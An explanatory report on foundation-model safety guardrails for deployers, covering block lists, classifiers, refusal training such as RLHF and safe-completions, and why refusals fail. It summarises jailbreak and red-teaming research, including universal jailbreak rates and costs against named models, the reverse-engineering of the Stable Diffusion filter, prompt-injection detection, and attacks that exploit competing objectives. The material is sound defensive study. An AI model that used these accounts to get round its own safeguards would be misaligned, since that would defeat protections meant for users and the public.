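# Safety guardrails on foundation models: how they work, how well they resist circumvention, and how a deployer can judge them

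## What safety guardrails are and how a request passes through them

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a broad mass of data, that companies can adapt to many products. GPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known families. The organisation that trains the model is its developer. A deployer, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot or a school with a tutoring app, is an organisation that builds the model into a product or service and offers it to users. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments might regulate AI at the point of use, adds a third role for anyone who trains the finished model further on new data (fine-tuning) or wraps new software around it. This role matters because fine-tuning can remove protections that the developer trained in.

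A foundation model can write almost anything, including text that breaks the law or helps someone hurt people. Guardrails, also called safeguards, are the measures that developers and deployers use to try to prevent this. They serve two purposes, and a guardrail can serve one well and the other badly.

One purpose of guardrails is to keep illegal or policy-breaking content out of everyday use. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examines the rules that 30 developers set for their users. The policies most often banned misinformation and harassment (26 policies each), followed by privacy violations, discrimination and material that harms children (21 each). Only seven explicitly named weapons. Such content is usually harmful in itself, so even one abusive or defamatory reply is a failure.

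The other purpose is to prevent serious misuse, chiefly cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Here developers worry less about any single reply. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a person with a basic scientific education would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make progress towards such a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, makes a similar assumption for biology and chemistry. Both assumptions are judgements rather than measurements, and Anthropic concedes that a short exchange might be enough to produce a useful plan. But if they are right, a safeguard that lets through one bad answer in a hundred could be unacceptable in a children's app and still seriously hinder someone trying to build a weapon.

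### Two requests and six checks

For example, a deployer might build a homework app for chemistry students on a developer's model, which the app reaches through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). One user asks why the label on a bottle of bleach warns against mixing it with other cleaners. Another asks for instructions for making a nerve agent. The checks below are in a typical order, though real systems merge or skip some. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same path more simply, as a check on the request, then the model, then a check on the response, with rules and monitoring alongside.

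Account checks happen before either user types a question. The deployer runs the sign-up and decides what to ask its users, but the developer normally knows only the deployer's account. In *API Safeguards Tools*, a help page for deployers, Anthropic invites but doesn't require them to send an ID for each end user, scrambled to protect privacy, so that it can trace violations more precisely. The account can also determine how strict the later checks are. OpenAI refuses more readily when it rates an account as higher risk, and it is somewhat less strict with vetted security researchers and life-science organisations. Account checks don't depend on the content of the question, and both users of the homework app pass them.

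A block list may come next. This is a fixed list of words, patterns or file fingerprints, and a match triggers a refusal. The developer and the deployer can each run one. It checks only the literal text or file, so the bleach question passes unless "bleach" is on the list, and the nerve agent request is stopped only if it contains a listed term. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company compares images uploaded to its own products with fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material. The same check may not cover images that users upload to a deployer's app.

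An input classifier is a separate model that scores the prompt for harmful content. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system blocks the exchange or sends it for a further check. The developer usually runs this layer for its own API, and the deployer can add another. The classifier can use more than the latest message. A 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, on its members' practice lists conversation history, a user's past interactions and even the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. OpenAI starts with a fast classifier that determines only whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. The bleach question could well trip it, but a flag at this point leads to a closer check, not a refusal. When a classifier at Anthropic detects a probable attempt to generate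 spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer the model's reply instead of blocking the exchange.

If the request reaches the model, the model may refuse it. The developer instilled this behavior before release, through training that rewards declining harmful requests, and no one operates it at the moment of use. The model can see the whole conversation, including any instructions from the deployer, but not what the same person asked from another account. In OpenAI's biology tests, which left out all the other layers, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 for handling severe requests safely and 0.978 for not refusing benign ones. The model would refuse most plainly worded requests about nerve agents, but on those figures it would also refuse about two in a hundred harmless questions of the kind in OpenAI's test set.

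An output classifier checks the answer before the user gets all of it. Again, the developer usually runs it, and the deployer can add its own. It checks what the model actually wrote, which may be plainly harmful even when the question looked innocent. OpenAI's version for higher-risk uses starts while the model is still writing. If the model's activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check examines the content, then either resumes the text or stops it for good. Conversations that the fast topical classifier flagged go to a slower reasoning model, which sorts the response by threat type and blocks it if it is high-risk. The student with the bleach question might notice a short delay.

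Review of the logs comes last, and it is the only stage that can connect exchanges across sessions and accounts. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report points out that classifiers can be more powerful here because no user is waiting for them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) argues that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many tasks and accounts, so analysing each exchange and discarding it at once is not enough. The company therefore began keeping data for 30 days with its model Claude Fable 5, which many customers in regulated industries found hard to accept. In response, it plans to introduce an option, in phases from autumn 2026, that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems scan the logs, and the customer's staff review whatever is flagged. A deployer that chooses this option takes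 on part of the last layer itself, and its staff must review the flags for them to be of use. The user who wanted a nerve agent may receive a warning or a ban and, in severe cases, be reported to the police.

### The remaining safeguards

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which the AI governance research organisation published in August 2026, sorts current practice into three levels. Data filtering and post-training (the later training that includes refusal training) belong to the model level, monitoring and access control to the deployment level, and evaluations before release to the governance level. By that division, five out of the six checks in the homework app are deployment-level measures, and only the trained refusal is part of the model. A few other safeguards have no fixed place in the queue:

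- Training-data filtering (model level): the developer removes hazardous material from the data so that the model doesn't learn it.
- System prompt (deployment level): standing instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the deployer or developer puts in front of every conversation.
- Rate limits (deployment level): a cap on how many requests an account can send in a given time, which slows down anyone who needs many attempts.
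- Identity checks (deployment level): proof of who a user is, often in exchange for wider access.
- Acceptable use policy (closest to the governance level, though GovAI lists only evaluations there): the developer's binding rules on what people may use the model for.

The other safeguards largely exist to enforce acceptable use policies. A developer makes its policy binding by writing it into its terms of service or the model's licence, and can then limit or ban users who break it. Klyman distinguishes these policies, which govern what users may do, from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model does. Refusal training and classifiers are ways of turning an acceptable use policy into a model behaviour policy. Acceptable use policies differ a lot. Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions across the 30 developers as of April 2024. Anthropic's policy included 69 of them, while the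 policy of Writer, a smaller company, included 14. Developers alone decided what was acceptable, and they rarely explained how they enforced their policies. A deployer therefore can't tell much from a policy's contractual bans about what the system will stop.

### Words for failure

A jailbreak is an input or strategy that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have prevented. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. There is no agreed threshold for "most". Anthropic's safeguards report refers to detailed and accurate answers to the majority of questions in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of models by the research group FAR.AI, requires a success rate above 75% in at least one of five domains. Counts of universal jailbreaks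 from two studies may not be comparable unless both use the same definition.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the safeguards fail. These two shares can differ widely. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests and gets through 50 times, each time on a different request, the rate is 5% of attempts but 50% of requests. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of getting through at least once. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, that chance would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, over 100 attempts. One of OpenAI's tests accounts for this by allowing *n* attempts and passing the model only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them.

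Real attempts aren't independent. An adaptive attacker is a tester who knows the defence and changes approach in response to it, so the fiftieth attempt is likely to be better than the first. Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks can't establish how well it would resist an adaptive attacker.

Safeguards can also fail by blocking a legitimate request, which is called a false refusal. Any layer can cause one. If a student's question about bleach is refused, the cause may be the block list, a classifier or the model itself, and the student usually can't tell which.

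### Three kinds of attacker

A casual user asks directly or pastes in a jailbreak from a forum, and gives up if that fails. Trained refusals stop most direct requests. Pasted jailbreaks used to be a much bigger problem. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, universal jailbreaks were widely available when the company first committed to its current standard, and almost anyone could use them. Developers now patch exact wordings that circulate widely, according to Timm and colleagues.

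The success of a persistent amateur, someone with weeks to spend and no special skill, depends heavily on the model. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of mostly public jailbreak methods on the flagship models of four developers. They found 63 combinations that were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The average cost of finding one was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, and the cost of breaking the models differed by more than a hundredfold. These prices assume the testers' own toolkit, which an amateur would first have to build or obtain. A deployer that picks a well-defended model protects its own product, but the person it turns away can still use a weaker model.

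A funded expert has skill and can pay for time. When the same testers let experts choose the combinations, 385 out of 500 were universal against Grok and 231 out of 500 against Gemini. None were universal against Claude or GPT, as before, but the test left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, which a good expert would use. People can get past strong defences with enough effort. In a public challenge on an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, 339 participants got past them on the first of eight questions and only four did so on all eight, after an estimated minimum of 33 hours of work and an average of 50. A group with a budget could manage that much work more easily than a hobbyist could.

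Experts now need more effort to bypass guardrails, at least in some areas. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared two models released six months apart and found that a universal attack for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains, took about 40 times as much expert effort on the second. The institute also warns that a model's compliance doesn't show that the answer was correct or that a novice could use it. Despite this increase in effort, the government's press release for the same findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. Ansari's wider survey of controls on models in use similarly finds that they hold up against users of low to medium capability if the deployer cooperates, but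 that none is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

It therefore makes sense for a deployer to decide which of these people it expects before reading any test results. A tutoring app behind a school login will mostly have casual users, while a service that offers a powerful coding agent to anonymous accounts may have all three types.

### What a deployer has to find out

Developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so a deployer will have to work out some of the answers for itself. The questions build on one another roughly in this order:

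1. What will a block list catch in this product, and what will slip past it?
2. How dependable are the model's own refusals, and what weakens them?
3. Which classifiers check the traffic, and who sets their thresholds?
4. Do the layers fail separately, or can one attack defeat them all?
5. Which of the developer's safeguards actually reach this deployment?
6. How much skill, time and money does it take to get past them, and who measured it?
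7. How many legitimate users will run into a false refusal?
8. What has the developer disclosed about all this, and what has it left out?
9. Who does what when a safeguard fails after release?
10. How much can this particular use rest on the safeguards, and what needs some other protection?

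## Block lists and pattern rules: what they catch and what they miss

A block list checks only the literal text or file, so how well it works depends on its entries and its rule for what counts as a match.

### How matching works

Most text filters first normalise the text. They convert capitals to lower case, reduce different encodings of the same character to one and strip stray punctuation. "Bleach", "BLEACH" and "bleach!" then all match a single entry. Normalising only undoes the variations its designers anticipated, so unusual spellings can still get through.

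The software then searches for each entry, and the results depend heavily on how strictly it matches. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that cleans web pages before training. The pipeline rejects a page if the site's domain is on a published list, if the address contains certain terms as whole words, or if it contains terms from a second list anywhere, even inside a longer word. It also rejects a page if the address contains at least two terms from a third list of weaker signals. A rule that looks for "sex" anywhere in a text also blocks "Essex", while a whole-word rule allows "Essex" but misses "sexting" unless the list includes it.

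A regular expression describes a pattern instead of a fixed string. For example, "sixteen digits, with or without spaces" matches card numbers that nobody has put on a list, though it also matches some order numbers. Patterns work well for things with a fixed format but are worse at detecting intent. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested them on prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in a document to hijack a model that reads it. The patterns caught 68.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 12.9% of harmless texts, while a small language model trained for the task caught 99.4% and wrongly flagged 2.6%. But a learned filter can also do worse than patterns on both measures. Llama Guard 3 1B, a general-purpose safety classifier, caught 43.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 45.9% of harmless texts.

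The equivalent for images is hash matching. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only identical copies. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the image does, and two images count as a match if their hashes differ by less than a chosen cut-off. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for deployers, recommends perceptual hashing for known child sexual abuse material because it still works after someone has resized or compressed the image. A deployer needs both matching software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA or Meta's PDQ, and a list of hashes. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation both offer lists. New images aren't on any list, so the guide recommends classifiers for those.

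### Where lists run, and how a deployer adds one

Block lists can filter prompts, outputs and training data. Many lists for training data now contain web addresses rather than words. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) excluded 4.6 million domains from the Falcon models' training corpus and scored the remaining addresses by the words in them. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that address lists may remove much of the pornography but don't directly deal with abusive text on ordinary sites. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) therefore combined about 13 million domains with 36,289 words. Its list left out words that would have removed too much harmless text, and classifiers were added to cover the gaps.

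OpenAI checks every image uploaded to its products against the hashes from Take It Down, an NCMEC service for removing sexual images of children. Customers can get an exemption only if they meet strict conditions.

Deployers can add their own lists on commercial platforms. On Microsoft Foundry, a cloud platform for building on AI models, a deployer can create a named list of up to 10,000 terms. Each term can be up to 1,000 characters long and is either an exact match or a regular expression. The deployer attaches the list to a filter configuration, for prompts, outputs or both, and assigns it to a model. New terms can take about five minutes to work, so Microsoft advises waiting before testing them. Custom lists are a preview feature and, according to Microsoft, work only with the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud.

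The deployer's app also has to handle matches. A blocked prompt returns an error, but a blocked answer returns the normal success code, with the text cut off at the match and the reason in a separate field. An app that ignores this field could show the user part of an answer with no explanation. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* also warns that if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only sign is an error message in the results. A deployer that needs every message filtered has to check for this error and decide how the app should respond.

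### Why lists fail in both directions

A block list misses harmful messages that don't contain its entries. People can insult, threaten or ask for dangerous help in ordinary words, in a paraphrase or in a language the list doesn't cover. The list also flags harmless messages that contain an entry, such as a question about breast cancer or a news report about a bombing.

Two measures describe these failures. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are actually harmful. In this invented example, a deployer runs a word list on 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful:

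| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Harmless | 200 | 9,700 | 9,900 |

Recall is 40 out of 100, or 40%. Precision is 40 out of 240, or about 17%, so roughly five out of six flags are false alarms. Precision is this low even though the list flags only 2% of harmless messages, because harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 messages were harmful, the same list would flag about four of them and 202 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to 2%. Precision measured on one product is therefore a poor guide to precision on another product with different users.

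Precision can be very low even with hash matching. In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web for known child abuse images before training its models. The scan flagged 1,098,047 items, all of which Amazon removed and reported to NCMEC. After human review it confirmed 4,376 of them, a precision of 0.4%, and retracted the other reports. Precision was low partly because such images were rare in the data, and partly because Amazon had deliberately chosen an "over-inclusive threshold", according to a spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Such a threshold is reasonable for cleaning training data, where losing a harmless picture hardly matters, but it would be a bad choice for banning users or reporting them to the police. In its photo storage service, Amazon has people verify matches. It has since changed its training-data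 scan to reduce false alarms.

### The word list behind C4

The best-documented failure of a word list involves C4, a collection of web text that Google released and used to train its T5 model. Google started from an April 2019 snapshot of the web and removed every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, which is a much easier job because leaving out a harmless suggestion does little damage.

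Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus without the word list and studied what the list had removed. It had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but 21% of the text. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest, probably because one listed word was enough to remove a page and longer pages are more likely to contain one.

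In a random sample of 100,000 removed pages, grouped by topic, only 31% were in groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Among the identity terms checked, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to get a page removed. In a manual review of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% and 36%, respectively, were judged inoffensive or non-sexual.

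The losses also differed by dialect. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A statistical model trained on tweets assigned the dialects, and it may have labeled some pages African American English partly because they contained words on the list, which would exaggerate the gap. Even so, Dodge and colleagues advised against using block lists to filter web text, since a model trained on what remains will probably do worse on text from and about the groups most affected.

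The list removed a lot of text but still left much toxic language behind. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) checked the filtered corpus with a different word list and found toxic language in 0.01% of documents, while a classifier found it in 5.75%. The classifier marked a whole document as toxic if a single sentence was, so 5.75% may be too high. Even so, someone who checked the corpus only with another word list would have concluded that it was almost clean.

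### A list of concepts in Stable Diffusion

A filter that compares meanings rather than words can still have the weaknesses of a block list. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in 2022, came with such a filter. Another model, CLIP, converted each generated image into a vector, a long row of numbers that represents its content. The filter compared this vector with those of 17 fixed concepts and blacked out the image if its similarity to any of them exceeded that concept's cut-off. Three further concepts made the filter stricter when an image resembled them.

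The developers published the 17 vectors but didn't say which concepts they stood for. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) converted candidate words into vectors and compared them with the published ones. They recovered 15 of the concepts exactly and the other two nearly so. All 17 were sexual. The three extra concepts referred to children, but these only tightened the sexual checks, so the filter let through violent images of both children and adults. It also missed some sexual content.

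The filter also blocked harmless images. In a test with an ordinary request for a picture of Donald Trump in swimwear, it blocked 8 of 15 results, but none when the request named other people. The test was small and informal, but it shows that comparing meanings can cause false alarms that nobody would predict from the list.

The developers told the researchers that they had hidden the concepts to spare users from explicit terms. This left deployers with no easy way to learn that they needed a separate filter for violence. Rando and colleagues concluded that the filter was probably unsuitable for products with high safety standards and called for open documentation.

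### What has replaced lists, and where they still work

Classifiers now make most of the judgements about meaning. *Foundation Models as Guardrails*, a 2025 survey by Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, describes language models that assess prompts and answers, and models that assess images together with the accompanying text. Assessing image and text together matters because a caption can make a harmless picture abusive. According to the survey, keyword lists are fast and transparent but often fail on context, paraphrases and new attacks.

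Lists are still useful in front of a classifier. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers and kept 6,178 of the terms. Only documents containing at least two of them went on to a classifier, so more than 90% of documents needed only a simple text search. In tests, the list had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58%, falling to 44% when the team added ordinary web pages. This balance is sensible for a first stage because the classifier can correct the list's false alarms but never receives the documents the list misses. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

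The team also tried deleting everything the list flagged, without using the classifier. The model's average score on general tests fell by only about half a percentage point. A crude list can therefore be tolerable when its terms are narrow and technical, unlike those on the C4 list.

Adding a list to a good classifier seems to help less. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that searching for the names of hazardous items needed the least compute of the methods they tried. But adding this search to a trained classifier brought no consistent benefit, so they used the classifier alone.

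Lists work best for items that a deployer can specify exactly, such as a known illegal image, an account number format, a banned web address or a phrase that has caused trouble in its own product. A list catches such an item every time it appears in the specified form, and a new entry can take effect within minutes. If a list blocks something by mistake, anyone with access to it can see which entry caused the block. It's much harder to find out why a classifier blocked something.

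### What to check before relying on a list

A deployer should find out who maintains the list and what they made it for. Several training corpora depend on UT1, a collection of blocked addresses that schools use to control internet access. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) credits one person, Fabrice Prigent, with updating it two to three times a week. These updates are frequent but may depend heavily on him. Slang, web addresses and known abuse images change, so a list without a recent update date and a responsible owner probably misses a lot.

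Language coverage needs a separate check. Microsoft's ready-made profanity list in Foundry is in English, so a deployer with Spanish-speaking users would have to supply its own terms. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) found that the UT1 block list included too few Japanese sites. The paper describes adding rules based on the words that appeared on each site, with the known drawback that these would block many harmless sites. Translating an English list isn't enough, because a literal translation can miss local slang and block harmless words.

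A deployer can learn what a list wrongly blocks in a particular product only by trying it on that product's messages. The deployer can log matches for a week or two without blocking anything, then have someone read a sample of the flagged messages to estimate precision. Estimating recall takes more work because someone must read unflagged messages too. In the invented example above, 60 of the 9,760 unflagged messages were harmful, so a reader who checked 500 of them at random would find about three harmful ones.

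## Training a model to refuse: RLHF, its successors and why refusals are brittle

Refusal training aims to make a model respond to the meaning of a request, which a block list can't do. A base model, meaning one fresh from its main training run, has only learned to continue text, so it often continues a harmful request with a harmful answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B on 330 harmful requests. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and the safety-trained version to none. Under attack, though, the safety-trained version gave harmful answers to between 36.5% and 84.3% of harmful requests, depending on the attack and the test set. Much of this vulnerability comes from the way developers train refusals.

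### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rated higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This teaches a model the general manner of an assistant, but writing answers takes people much longer than comparing them.

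The second step therefore collects comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the raters ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so this produces a lot of data quickly. The pairs serve to train a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, or score, for a prompt and an answer. The scores predict which of two answers a person would choose:

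P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a and b are two answers to the same prompt, r(a) and r(b) are their scores, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%.

Suppose the prompt is the request for nerve agent instructions in the homework app. Answer a is a refusal, answer b is a partial recipe, and an untested reward model scores them 1.2 and −0.3. (These numbers are invented.) The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer the refusal with probability σ(1.5), or about 0.82. If the rater does, the training loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20, and the scores hardly change. If the rater prefers the recipe, the loss is −ln 0.18, or 1.70, and training pushes the scores together about four and a half times as hard as it pushes them apart when the rater prefers the refusal.

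The scores reflect the raters' disagreements. In the InstructGPT project, raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a separate experiment, reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of people whose rankings they hadn't been trained on. That is only slightly below human agreement, but it means the model trains towards a noisy target.

In the third step, the model writes answers to about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

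E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

- x is a prompt, y is the answer the model writes, and E is the average over many of both.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score.
- π is the model in training, and π₀ is the starting model, which has learned only from the demonstrations.
- KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the answers that π writes. It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they drift apart.
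- β sets how much this drift costs.

The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps the model's answers close to that range. Otherwise the model could drift towards odd text that happens to score well. β is typically small. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, and 0.0325 with larger reward models, which are harder to exploit this way.

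β can decide whether a model learns to refuse at all. In theory, the best trade-off multiplies the starting model's odds of answer a over answer b by e^((r(a) − r(b)) / β). Take the refusal and the recipe again, pretend they are the only possible answers, and suppose the starting model refuses 2% of the time. If β is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of e^3, or about 20, and the trained model refuses 29% of the time. If β is 0.05, the factor is e^30 and the model practically always refuses.

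These formulas are not specific to safety. Ouyang and colleagues asked the InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness to the user first during the model's training, even when a request was potentially harmful, and left the harder design decisions to later work. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. But RLHF produces refusals only if the developer includes harmful requests in the training prompts and the raters favour answers that decline them. A deployer therefore learns very little from being told only that a developer used RLHF.

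### From ratings to written rules

Human ratings are expensive, and a ranking doesn't record why the rater preferred one answer to another. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, replaces many of the ratings with an AI's judgements. The developer writes a set of principles. A model criticises and rewrites its own draft answers using them, and then a model picks the better of two answers by the same principles. These choices replace human comparisons in training the reward model. The mathematics stays the same, but the developer can change the standard by editing a document instead of retraining a team of raters.

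In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company points out a weakness that this method shares with ordinary RLHF. The written rules only help to produce labels, and the model in training has to infer the rules from many labelled examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules instead. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, to be helpful, without any safety data.
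2. It gives a model safety-related prompts together with the relevant part of the safety policy, and collects the reasoning and answers that result.
3. A second model with access to the policy filters out poor examples.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model on what remains. The model has to learn to recall the policy and reason about it unaided.
5. Reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning, with a reward model that can consult the policy.

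No person has to write or label the answers. OpenAI compared o1, its first model trained this way, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It highlighted two public tests, one of jailbreaks and one of harmless requests that look harmful. On these, o1 resisted more of the jailbreaks than the other models did and refused no more of the harmless requests. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method, because o1 also differed from the other models in its ability to reason. The two are hard to separate even in principle, since a model that can't reason before answering can't consult a policy first.

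### Judging the answer instead of the request

Deliberative alignment, as OpenAI first used it, still had the model choose between complying and refusing. This works badly for dual-use requests, which seek information that has both legitimate and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 for the same hazardous technical details. The model answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and flatly refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. It had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, and users can easily disguise what they intend.

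Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, judges the answer. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests something safer. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = h · s

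Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores removes any reward for help that is clearly unsafe. Suppose, again with invented scores, that a complete recipe for a nerve agent has a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0. Its reward is 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but of little use, so its reward might be 0.1. A refusal that explains the hazard and offers to cover the history of chemical weapons treaties might get 0.5. If the two scores were added instead, the recipe would get 0.9, not far below the bare refusal's 1.1.

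OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy, which had been based on whether a prompt sought advice on wrongdoing. The new test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, so a broad overview can be acceptable where step-by-step guidance isn't. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even the overview.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing o3 with GPT-5 and by training a smaller pair of models that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those two products differ in many other respects, however, so the smaller pair is better evidence about the method. Outside reviewers rated 90% of answers safe from the model with safe-completion training and 87% from the one with refusal training.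 They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. An automated grader rated the safe-completion model slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity. The main benefit seems to be more helpful answers at roughly equal safety.

The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. For a deployer worried about serious misuse, the severity of failures could matter more than their number.

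*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that steers the wording of a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing what the model refuses.

### What developers reported in September 2026

System cards now describe combinations of these methods, though not in enough detail to reproduce them. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure and says that reasoning helps its models follow specific policies. The company trained the model itself to treat higher-risk accounts more strictly, and added protections for users under 18 during the later stages of training.

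Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. It says that post-training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, the current version of Anthropic's written principles. Crowd workers still choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the models to find weaknesses.

The card also shows that refusals don't necessarily improve with each release. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A deployer that switches to a newer model should repeat its tests with the system prompt it uses.

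### Conflicting objectives and gaps in the training

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave the first influential account of why refusals fail. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long since superseded, on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' own red teaming. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude with none. The most effective combination of jailbreak methods succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude. For every request, at least one of 28 methods worked on each model. On 317 further requests not used to design the attacks, at least one of the methods tried worked on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

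They proposed two explanations, the first of which is competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. A prompt can put these goals in conflict, so that refusing would be an implausible continuation or would break an innocent-looking instruction. In one test on GPT-4, an attack that relied on such instructions succeeded on 25% of requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the instructions but kept the rest of the attack the same.

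Wei and colleagues trace this conflict to the training objective, because RLHF includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the earlier example, if the wording of a prompt cuts the starting model's chance of refusing from 2% to 0.01%, the trained model's chance falls from 29% to 0.2% with β at 0.5. With β at 0.05, the formula predicts near-certain refusal in both cases, provided that the reward model scores the answers correctly and training has covered prompts of this sort. So the penalty alone probably doesn't explain the failures, and gaps in the training must also play a part.

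These gaps are the other explanation, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization. Main training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it has never learned to refuse. InstructGPT gave an early sign of how this happens. It could sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was in English. Its helpfulness extended to those languages, but there was no guarantee that its refusals would too.

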